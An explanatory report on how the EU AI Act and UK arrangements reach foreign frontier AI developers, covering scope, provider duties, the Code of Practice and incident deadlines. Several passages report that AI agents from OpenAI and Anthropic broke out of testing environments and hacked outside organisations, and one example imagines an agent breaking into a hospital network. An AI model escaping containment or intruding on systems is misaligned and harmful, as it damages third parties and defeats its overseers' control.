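# EU and UK regulation of frontier AI developers: whose rules foreign companies answer to

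## Two regimes, and what it means to answer to a regulator

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current highest level of capability. Few companies qualify, and most of them are American. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are based in San Francisco. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, is based in London but belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company. Mistral, the best-known developer in the EU, is based in Paris. Jonathan Reynolds, the UK's Business Secretary, told BBC television in early December 2026 that frontier development happens in the United States and that China follows after a time lag, Nation.Cymru reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

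People and businesses in the EU and the UK use these companies' models, so both have a reason to regulate firms that are mostly based elsewhere. The EU passed a binding law, the AI Act, which covers any company that puts a model on the EU market. The UK has passed no law for frontier developers and relies on agreements under which the companies let a government institute test their models.

### Claim and enforcement

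Lawyers say a law has extraterritorial reach when it is meant to bind people or companies outside the territory of the state that made it. Any legislature can pass such a law, but making a foreign company obey it takes officials with the legal power to investigate and punish, and something the company would lose by refusing, such as money or access to customers.

The AI Act's timetable is an example. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 (Radel-Cormann, *Early application of the AI Act*, 2025). The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them against new models until August 2026, according to *EU AI Act* (2025) by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. An American company that released a new model in the EU in October 2025 without publishing the summary of training content that the Act requires would have been in breach from the day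 of release, but the Commission could not have fined it for the next ten months.

No UK statute obliges a developer to show British officials a model before release. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all give the UK's testing institute early access, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* (August 2026). The UK was getting this cooperation during the year in which the EU had a legal claim that it could not enforce.

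### The EU regime

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. That day, the European Commission described it in *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024) as the world's first comprehensive regulation of AI. Much of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, but the part that matters most to frontier developers covers general-purpose AI models. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online copy, defines these as models that show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different products. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are standard cases. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market.

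The Act places its duties on the provider. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay for it. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. Neither definition depends on where the provider is located, and *Article 2*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, explicitly applies the Act to providers in the Union and to providers "in a third country". Since Brexit the UK has been a third country like the United States, so the Act treats Google DeepMind's London address no differently from an American one. Gemini also carries Google's name, so its provider may be a company in the American group and not the London laboratory. The Commission is Mistral's home regulator but a foreign one for nearly every other frontier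 developer, and exactly when it has authority over them depends on how a model reaches EU customers.

All providers of general-purpose models must keep certain documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Act calls the most capable models "models with systemic risk" and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one. Providers of these models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of human control. The European Commission set out these duties in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the day after enforcement began.

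The AI Office is responsible for supervision. It is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency, and the Act's references to the Office legally mean the Commission. A decision to fine an American developer would therefore come from the same institution that negotiates the EU's trade relations with Washington. The Commission's *European AI Office* page lists more than 125 staff in six units, one of which handles AI safety. The Office can evaluate models, request information from providers, ask them to take corrective measures and apply sanctions. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* (December 2026).

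### The UK regime

British ministers have preferred to regulate AI where people use it. A March 2023 white paper left the subject to existing regulators, and ministers still take that approach. When an MP complained in May 2026 that the government depended on voluntary commitments from developers, the minister began by replying that a series of rules already applies to AI systems "at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. Those rules come from general law, including data protection, equality and consumer law, and from regulators such as Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. They bind foreign companies in various ways, but none requires a developer to submit a frontier model for safety testing.

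The AI Security Institute (AISI) does that testing by agreement. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it, which Thian, in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, interpreted as a shift towards security threats and crime. In mid-2026 the institute reported that it had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and that it tested leading models before and after release. In July 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, moved responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet lists the transfer among changes meant to strengthen that centre. The transfer brought the institute closer to the Prime Minister but gave it no power over developers.

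Burnham's actions on 30 November 2026 show the difference between the regimes. After speaking to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. When a parliamentary committee asked that day whether a dedicated AI bill would follow, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, and the government has set no timetable for a bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had been more dismissive at the Labour Party conference in September, refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

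The AI Office and AISI are closer in resources than their legal positions suggest. Their staff figures are not directly comparable, because the AI Office's includes lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI, while AISI's covers only technical staff. Still, AISI has built a large technical operation without the right to demand access to a model. The AI Office has that right, but it also has responsibilities other than safety.

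Britain published a white paper and set up a testing institute before the EU's AI Act became law. Since August 2024, most of the legal change has come from the EU.

| Date | Regime | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | UK | The government publishes its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* |
| November 2023 | UK | The government hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and sets up the institute now called AISI |
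| May 2024 | UK | At the Seoul summit, which the UK co-hosts with South Korea, leading developers make voluntary safety commitments |
| 1 August 2024 | EU | The AI Act enters into force |
| July 2025 | EU | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they meet the Act's duties |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin |
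| July 2026 | UK | The Prime Minister moves AISI to the Cabinet Office |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | The AI Office begins to enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| October 2026 | EU | The Commission sends requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Early December 2026 | EU | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies |
| Early December 2026 | UK | There is still no frontier AI bill and no timetable for one, according to Business Quarter |

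### Three tests

Whether a company answers to a regulator depends on three questions:

1. Does the law claim authority over the company?
2. Does the company act on that claim?
3. Can the regulator impose a cost if the company refuses?

The text of a law usually settles, at least in outline, which companies a regulator has authority over. The AI Act covers OpenAI and Anthropic because they sell their models in the EU. UK law covers them for some purposes, such as the handling of personal data, but contains no duties written for developers of frontier models. Disputes arise over edge cases. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of testing environments and hacked outside organisations. Because the Act has an exemption for research, it is open to dispute whether the Commission can act on events that took place during a test.

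Conduct is harder to interpret because a company can do what a law requires for reasons of its own. A developer that publishes a safety policy may be following the AI Act, American law, its investors' wishes, or a plan that predates them all. The best evidence of a regulator's influence is therefore something the company would probably not have done without the regulator. For example, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the testing incidents, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU, and by December a Commission spokesperson had told Bloomberg that both companies had replied. Cooperation with AISI is also conduct, and it may give British officials a closer look at a model than a written reply would, but a developer could end it at any time without breaking any law made for frontier models.

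A company that refuses a regulator's demands may face a fine or the threat of binding rules. A fine of 3% of yearly sales would be large for any of these companies, and a company that wants European customers cannot easily ignore the authority that imposes it. A state without such powers can still threaten to acquire them. Narayan did this in August 2026, according to IBTimes UK, by saying that binding rules remained possible if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. That threat has weakened now that the Prime Minister has put an international agreement ahead of a British bill.

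Regulators face risks too. Formal proceedings could worsen the EU's dispute with President Trump, who has accused it of using its technology laws to target American firms. In Britain, Reynolds was asked in December whether the law should force developers to allow independent testing, and answered that the UK might then lose the use of frontier models altogether. Reynolds said that having rules but "no one to regulate" would be as bad as having every developer and no rules. If Reynolds is right about losing the models, developers have more leverage over the British government than it has over them, and AISI's access depends partly on ministers not trying to make it compulsory. But Reynolds was defending government policy, and OpenAI and Anthropic still do business in the EU under a binding law. That is only partial evidence against the prediction, because the British market is smaller and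 a developer might find it easier to give up.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Statutes and official guidance are the best evidence of what a state claims, but they cannot show that anyone complies. The Commission's guidelines on who counts as a provider of a general-purpose model are also not binding, as Cleary Gottlieb points out, and a court could read the Act differently.

Rulings show whether a judge or regulator has applied a European or British rule to a particular foreign company, and sometimes whether the company then paid or changed its product. The useful ones come from older areas of law such as data protection and copyright. By early December 2026 the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act. A data protection fine is good evidence of how foreign AI companies respond to European regulators, but it supports only cautious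 conclusions about the AI Act, which is a different law with different enforcers.

Company documents show which rules a developer names when it explains its own behaviour. A safety framework that cites the AI Act is some evidence that the Act influences the company, but the developer chose what to put in the framework. If a document does not mention a law, the company may disregard that law, or its lawyers may have seen no need to mention it.

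Decisions about which governments get to test a model, and when, are harder for a company to treat as public relations, because handing over an unreleased model exposes its faults and takes staff time. IBTimes UK reported Narayan's boast that Britain is the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. This would be strong evidence of influence, but Narayan is the minister responsible for the policy, and the reasons a company grants or withholds access seldom become public.

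The enforcement record is the most direct evidence of what happens to a company that refuses to comply, and so far it is short. By early December 2026, the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for four months. Bloomberg reported that proceedings were planned, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the decision could slip to January. On the record, the Commission would confirm only its requests for information. The lack of fines could reflect compliance, a cautious regulator, or the time an investigation takes. Enforcement against models already on the EU market before August 2025 does not begin until August 2027, so there is no record for them yet.

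## When the EU AI Act applies to a developer based elsewhere

The AI Act applies to foreign developers through Article 2(1), which lists the people and companies the Act covers. Point (a) treats providers in third countries like those in the Union, so coverage depends on whether a model has reached the EU market and who put it there, regardless of where the company trained it.

Lawmakers explained some of their intentions in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot impose a duty on its own. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties for model providers began, give a more detailed interpretation. They do not bind the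 Court of Justice of the European Union, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a foreign developer that reads the Act differently should expect to argue its case with the Commission.

### Models, systems and output

Most of Article 2(1) concerns AI systems, which are finished tools that people can use. A model is a component of a system, and under recital 97 it becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system with GPT models running inside it. The table follows the version of Article 2(1) on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which includes the 2026 amendments.

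| What happens | Whom the Act covers if it is an AI system | Whom the Act covers if it is only a model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone first supplies it on the EU market | The provider | The provider |
| Someone supplies it for first use in the EU, or starts using their own there | The provider | Nobody |
| A person or company in the EU uses it professionally | That user, whom the Act calls a deployer | Nobody |
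| Someone imports or distributes it in the EU | The importer or distributor | Nobody |
| It runs abroad and someone uses its output in the EU | The foreign provider and the foreign deployer | Nobody |

The rule on output, in point (c), can cover a company that has sold nothing in Europe. According to Recital 22, lawmakers added the rule to stop companies from avoiding the Act. For example, an EU company might send data abroad to a contractor that runs a high-risk AI system on it and returns the results. The system would affect people in the EU even though nobody had placed it on the EU market. The recital refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", which is narrower than the wording of the article, so a foreign company whose output reaches Europe by accident can argue that the Act does not apply to it.

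The output rule does not extend to models as such, because point (c) names only AI systems. Point (a) names systems and models separately, which suggests the omission from point (c) was deliberate. The omission also fits the Act's definitions, because a model needs an interface before anyone can use its output, and adding one makes it a system. Recital 97 confirms that the duties of model providers begin once a model is on the market.

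People in the EU can use a model's output without the model's developer having duties under the Act. Suppose a consultancy in New York uses an American model, which its developer does not offer in Europe, to write a market study for a client in Lyon. The Act applies to the consultancy as the deployer of a system whose output the client uses in the EU, though it has few rules for systems that write market studies. The developer has no duties for the model. Under the guidelines and the European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, a developer may count as having placed a model on the market if it uses the model internally in a process essential to a service for others. That would not cover the developer in this example, which only sold access to an American customer.

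### What counts as the EU market

Article 3(10) defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. This covers a company's free chatbot as well as a paid one. Recital 109 excludes people who develop or use models for non-professional purposes or scientific research.

Recital 97 mentions software libraries, application programming interfaces (APIs, through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers), direct downloads and physical copies. The European Commission's guidelines expand this to nine examples, adding cloud services, copies on a customer's own infrastructure, chatbots on a website, mobile apps in an app store and the internal processes already mentioned. Each case still needs its own assessment, but the list leaves out few commercial routes. The list sets no minimum number of customers,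 and a copy on one customer's servers can be enough, so a developer that offers a model only to a few selected European firms could still be placing it on the market.

Under the Act, providers have until August 2027 to comply for models first placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training that gives the model its general abilities. It treats anything the original provider does to the model afterwards as further development of the same model. An American company that launched a model in the EU in June 2025 and has improved it ever since, without a new pre-training run, therefore still has until August 2027. A competitor that launched a newly pre-trained model there in September 2025 had to comply from the day of launch.

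### Models that reach the EU through someone else

If a developer sells a model only to customers outside the EU, but one of them builds it into a product sold in the EU, the Commission considers the model to have entered the EU market when the product did, and the original developer to be its provider. Suppose a start-up in Leeds licenses a model to a software firm in Bristol, whose app later goes on sale in Ireland. The start-up becomes a provider under the AI Act on the day the app launches in Ireland, though it may not know about the launch.

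The start-up can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", which includes ruling out any use of the model in systems meant for the EU market. The firm in Bristol then becomes the provider of the model as well as of its own app. The Commission does not specify what form the exclusion must take, so it is unclear whether a licence clause is enough or the developer must also block European users.

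This approach follows from the definition of making available. Supply counts only if it is for distribution or use on the EU market, so a developer that forbids European use can reasonably deny that it supplied the model for that purpose. A developer that has not mentioned Europe has a weaker argument. The Commission also wanted to ensure that every general-purpose model in use in the EU complies with the Act.

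The part about the customer is harder to reconcile with the Act. Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has one developed, and the firm in Bristol did neither, because it licensed a finished product. A court might decide that the Commission has stretched the definition, but it might also be reluctant to leave a model on the EU market with nobody responsible for it. If the Commission is right, the firm would owe the AI Office documentation about training that it did not carry out and may know little about. Few companies could meet that duty without the developer's help, so it would probably discourage them from bringing in excluded models.

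### The authorised representative

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there, by written mandate, before placing a model on the EU market. The representative can be a person or a firm, and the definition does not exclude a company's own EU subsidiary. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that the EU's data protection law, Digital Services Act and medical device rules contain similar requirements, which give people in Europe a contact they can easily reach.

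According to the copy of Article 54 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative must check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties. It must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's launch, supply information when the AI Office makes a reasoned request, and cooperate in any action the Office takes over the model. The mandate must allow the Office to deal with the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why.

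For a company with no European office, appointing a representative under Article 54 creates a contact whom EU law binds directly, since Article 2(1) also covers representatives. It also puts the company's documentation within the AI Office's reach. The representative's duty to resign and report the company is potentially the most useful part, but how well it works will depend on who is appointed. A subsidiary is unlikely to report its parent company, and an outside law firm knows only what its client shows it. Article 54 does not make the representative liable for the provider's fines, so the appointment gives the Commission no assets to pursue.

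Providers of open-source models do not need an EU representative if they publish the model's weights (the numerical values it learns in training) and information on its architecture and use. Under the European Commission's strict interpretation, a licence is not open source if it allows only research or requires special permission above a certain number of users. The exception also excludes models with systemic risk, so a frontier developer cannot avoid appointing a representative by releasing its best model as open source. The exception mainly helps smaller foreign developers, which must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. If one of them ignored those duties, the AI Office would have to pursue a company abroad that has no representative in the EU.

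### One supervisor for the whole EU

The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's duties for model providers, so an American developer cannot get a more lenient supervisor for its models by choosing where in the EU to base its headquarters or representative. The same rule applies to Mistral, whose models the French authorities do not supervise under the Act. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, the location of a company's main European establishment largely determines which national authority takes the lead.

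In July 2026 lawmakers widened this arrangement. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) repeats that only the Commission has authority over models. It also makes the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model, even if the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. The Office therefore supervises both ChatGPT and the models inside it. National authorities still supervise some systems, including those in products with their own EU safety rules. If an unrelated French company builds a product on OpenAI's models, a national authority will usually supervise the product while the AI Office supervises the model.

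The country where a company or its legal representative is based still plays a minor role. When the AI Office requests information about a system under its control, it must send a copy to that country's authority.

### Copyright and training abroad

The Act requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, even if it trained its model entirely outside the EU. EU law generally permits text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large numbers of works, unless the author, publisher or other rightsholder has opted out. Providers must respect these opt-outs.

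In recital 106, the European Parliament and Council apply this duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage on the EU market by training under weaker copyright standards.

A foreign developer can object that copyright is territorial, meaning that copying is governed by the law of the country where it takes place. If a company copies French novels onto servers in Virginia, American law determines whether the copying was legal, and a publisher's opt-out under an EU directive has no force there. On this view, the EU is applying its copyright rules to acts outside its authority.

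However, the Act does not make the copying in Virginia unlawful. It sets a condition for selling a model in the EU, much as EU safety rules do for toys made abroad, and a developer can avoid the condition by staying out of the market. Recital 108 supports this interpretation, as it provides that the AI Office is to check whether the provider has met its duties without examining the training data work by work, and that the Act leaves copyright enforcement unchanged. A French publisher whose opt-out was ignored would gain no new claim for damages, but the developer would risk a fine from the Commission.

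The developer has a better argument about the wording. The phrase about jurisdiction appears only in a recital, while Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If that law does not govern copying in Virginia, a policy that ignores European opt-outs there might still comply with it. But Article 53 specifically mentions opt-outs, and a duty that did not apply to training abroad would mean little for the American companies that build most frontier models. The lawmakers' version therefore seems more likely to prevail, but the Court of Justice would have to settle the point. This is one of the easiest of the Act's demands on foreign companies to challenge.

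### Four cases

#### An American company sells API access in Paris

Suppose an American company has no European office and runs its model on servers in Oregon. It places the model on the EU market when it first opens the API to EU customers, because the guidelines are based on where the model is available, not where the hardware is. The company is the model's provider and must appoint a representative before opening the API to them. If a customer in Paris uses the API to build a legal research tool, the customer becomes the provider of that tool, and the American company remains the provider of the model.

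A frontier developer in California may have to notify the European Commission about a model before training it, and well before it sells anything in Europe. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations, and the Commission expects them to estimate the figure before the large pre-training run begins. That expectation is in tension with the Act's exemption for research and development before launch.

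#### An American company bars EU users

If the company's terms forbid use in the EU and it blocks European customers, it has not placed the model on the EU market, so it needs no representative or copyright policy under the Act. The same is true of a company that launches in the United States first and in Europe four months later, until the European launch. A person in Berlin getting around the block should not change this, although the Commission might question an exclusion that the company made no effort to enforce. If an American customer ignores the terms and sells a product containing the model in Germany, the Commission would treat the customer as the model's provider.

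Barring EU users gives the company less protection from the rules for AI systems. A recruiter in Chicago could use the company's chatbot to rank candidates for an employer in Belgium, who would use the chatbot's output in the EU. The Act would apply to the recruiter as a deployer. As worded, Article 2(1) would also apply the Act to the company as the chatbot's provider, though the company could argue that it never intended the output to be used in the EU.

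#### A French firm builds on downloaded American weights

A firm in Lyon downloads an American model from a public repository and builds a customer service product with it. The model's provider is the American developer that uploaded it, not the repository's owner. The Lyon firm is the provider of its own product. Downloading the model does not make the firm its importer, because the Act's importer category applies only to AI systems. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the companies involved into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The Lyon firm is an integrator, and may also be a fine-tuner if it trains the model further on its own data.

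Further training makes the firm a provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. Suppose the American developer used 6 × 10^25 operations and the Lyon firm adds 5 × 10^24. A third of the original is 2 × 10^25, so the firm is far below the threshold, and the American developer remains the only provider.

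Suppose now that the developer has not disclosed its figure and the Lyon firm cannot estimate it. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission then sets the limit at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The same further training now exceeds the limit, so the Lyon firm becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission. An American company's decision to keep its training figures secret can therefore change a French firm's legal position. The French firm's duties cover only the modification, however, and the Commission thinks few modifications are currently large enough to qualify.

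If the developer's licence clearly excluded the EU, the firm would be worse off, because the Commission would treat it as the provider of the whole model as soon as it sold its product in France. The firm probably could not rely on the open-source exception, because a licence that forbids use in the EU does not meet the Commission's test of free use.

#### A model made in London and sold in both markets

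A London company that sells a model in the UK and the EU has the same EU duties as an American one, including appointing a representative in the EU. Its UK sales are irrelevant to the AI Act, but the duties apply to the model as a whole. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, starting with the pre-training run. A London company with such a model must therefore manage risks in the work it does in London, although no British statute for frontier models requires it to, and its British customers may benefit as a result.

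If the Commission ordered the company to recall the model, the order would apply only to the EU market, and the company could keep selling the model in Britain. If the provider is an American parent company rather than the London laboratory, as may be the case with Gemini, the parent has to appoint the representative.

### How much the text proves

The Act's text is strong evidence that the EU means to regulate foreign model developers. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in more than thirty places and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but the European Parliament and Council left Article 2(1)(a), Article 54 and the definition of placing on the market unchanged. Together, these provisions apply the Act to providers in third countries.

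The evidence is weaker for two claims that rest only on the Commission's guidelines and are not stated in the Act. The first is that a developer can become a provider through a customer's product. The second is that a company becomes a new provider if it modifies a model using a third of the original computing power. The Commission has reserved the right to revise its guidelines, and the Court of Justice could reject them on either point.

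The Act's text gives some indication of what a company could lose by refusing to comply, though it cannot show which companies do comply. A developer that sells models in the EU has revenue at stake there, which gives the Commission leverage even if the company has no EU office. A developer that the Act reaches only through a customer's product, or through output that someone else uses in the EU, may have no revenue or property there. The AI Office's new power to inspect companies over their AI systems covers only premises inside the EU, so the Commission would have very little leverage over such a developer.

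## What the EU requires of developers of general-purpose models

Article 53 of the AI Act sets out the basic duties of every model provider. Article 55 adds safety duties for models with systemic risk, and in practice these duties fall on frontier developers. The Act covers all of this in a few paragraphs, so most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's guidelines and the voluntary Code of Practice.

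### The computing thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its range of abilities, which is hard to check. The European Commission therefore looks first at how much computation went into training, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission will normally regard a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters (weights) on a large amount of data, which is a small model by current standards. The Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect measure of ability, but a company can estimate it fairly easily.

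The threshold of 10^23 operations has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it, because it does one narrow job. An unusually capable model still counts if it was trained with fewer than 10^23.

The threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, is a hundred times higher, and lawmakers wrote it into the Act itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the underlying test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and a model that passes the threshold is only presumed to have them. The Commission can change the figure as technology develops, without a new act of Parliament and Council.

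A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The notice must estimate the model's training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and explain how the provider reached the estimate. The provider can also argue in the notice that the model should be exempt. Its best argument is usually that the model is well behind the frontier, because high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission accepts that this level will rise over time, so the developer of a modest model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations has a better case now than in 2024. Safeguards are not grounds for exemption, since the Commission regards them as part of meeting the duties. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

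The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, so designation could be a way to regulate AI agents built on smaller models. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk.

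### What every provider must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* contains four duties, and each produces information for a different audience.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Does it apply to open-source models? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results | The AI Office and national authorities, if they ask | Only if the model has systemic risk |
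| Information about the model's abilities and limits | Companies that build products on the model | Only if the model has systemic risk |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Nobody in particular, as the Act does not require publication | Yes |
| A summary of the content used for training | The public | Yes |

Providers must prepare technical documentation and keep it current, but the AI Office does not automatically receive it. An ordinary model could stay on the market for years without an official reading its documentation. The law firm Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the standard documentation form in the Code's Transparency chapter.

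Companies that build on a model need enough information to understand it and to meet their own duties under the Act. If an American developer gave a Dutch software firm only marketing material, the firm could complain through a channel that the European Commission has set up for this purpose. The developer can still protect its trade secrets, so the two companies may disagree about how much the Dutch firm needs to know.

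The Code's Copyright chapter covers how signatories should put their copyright policy into practice. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, they must not collect pirated material when they crawl the web, and they must respect opt-outs, limit infringing output and accept complaints. The Code encourages but does not require them to publish a summary of the policy.

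The training summary is the only one of the four that everyone can read. In July 2025 the Commission published a template for it, under which providers list their main data collections and explain their other sources, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. The Commission wants the summary to help copyright holders use their rights. A newspaper could learn from it that a developer had used a particular large dataset, but not necessarily which of the newspaper's articles were in it.

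### The safety framework

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into ten commitments.

A signatory first writes a framework describing how it will find, measure and reduce risks. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as threats to public mental health or to democracy.

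For each of the four risks, the company sets measurable tiers based on what a model can do and describes the safeguards a model would need at each tier. At least one tier must be beyond the current model's abilities. The company also has to estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning.

The company itself decides how much risk is acceptable. It must justify that decision, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with developing or selling a model only if the risk stays within the limit. If the risk exceeds the limit, the company must take whatever steps are needed, which can include withholding or withdrawing the model. The framework must also describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence these decisions. A developer that lets American or British officials influence its launches should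 therefore disclose this to the AI Office in its framework.

A signatory must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before launch. It must then give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days. Because the notice can be due before the main training run, a company may have to finish its framework months before it has a model to sell.

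### The model report

The framework covers the company's general approach, and a separate report covers each model. Signatories must write the report before launch and give the AI Office access to it by launch day. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve a model or read its report before customers start using the model.

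The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each such evaluation, so that officials can look at the model's behaviour as well as its scores. It must also include the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything) and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

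Companies can redact the report only where national security law requires it. If the US government classified the results of an American developer's test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge, for example, the AI Office might see that the developer had run the test but not see the results.

Signatories must update the report if a serious incident, a near miss or a significant change to the model undermines their reasoning. They must also update it every six months for their most capable models, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries.

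### Outside evaluators and security

Under the Code, signatories must supplement their own tests with tests by qualified evaluators who do not depend on them financially or otherwise. They must give these evaluators adequate time, computing power and access. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks. Access can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because testing the finished product may show only that it refuses dangerous requests, not what it could do if someone got around the refusals. Evaluators do not have to be European, so an American developer could meet the commitment by hiring an American testing company.

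A company can skip outside evaluation if the new model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable while there are few qualified evaluators, but it gives a company that dislikes outside scrutiny a reason not to search hard.

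After launch, signatories must give independent researchers free access to their most capable models. They cannot retaliate against researchers who publish their findings responsibly, and they can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

The Code's security commitment is mainly about preventing theft of a model's weights. Each company decides which attackers it must be able to resist, but these must include insiders and criminal groups of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. Each company also decides whether to prepare for foreign intelligence services. A company does not need these protections for a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

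### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets exact deadlines for signatories, which depend on the harm a model directly or indirectly led to.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
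| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each deadline runs from the day the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The order of the deadlines probably reflects how quickly a harm can spread. A cyberattack still under way may reach other targets within days, while a death may take longer to connect to a model.

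Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its AI agent has broken into a hospital's network. Its first report is due by 6 March and must cover what happened, who was harmed and how the developer is responding. If the problem continues, the developer must send an update by 3 April. If the developer resolves it on 20 April, a final report with an analysis of the causes is due by 19 June. If the break-in irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operations, the first report could be due by 3 March.

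The testing incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 fit the five-day category best, if the Act applies to them at all. Signatories do not have to report every near miss, but they must track information about near misses and include any pattern connected to a later incident in their report on that incident. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

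### A company that fine-tunes someone else's model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. It seldom uses enough computation to exceed the one-third limit that would make a company a provider.

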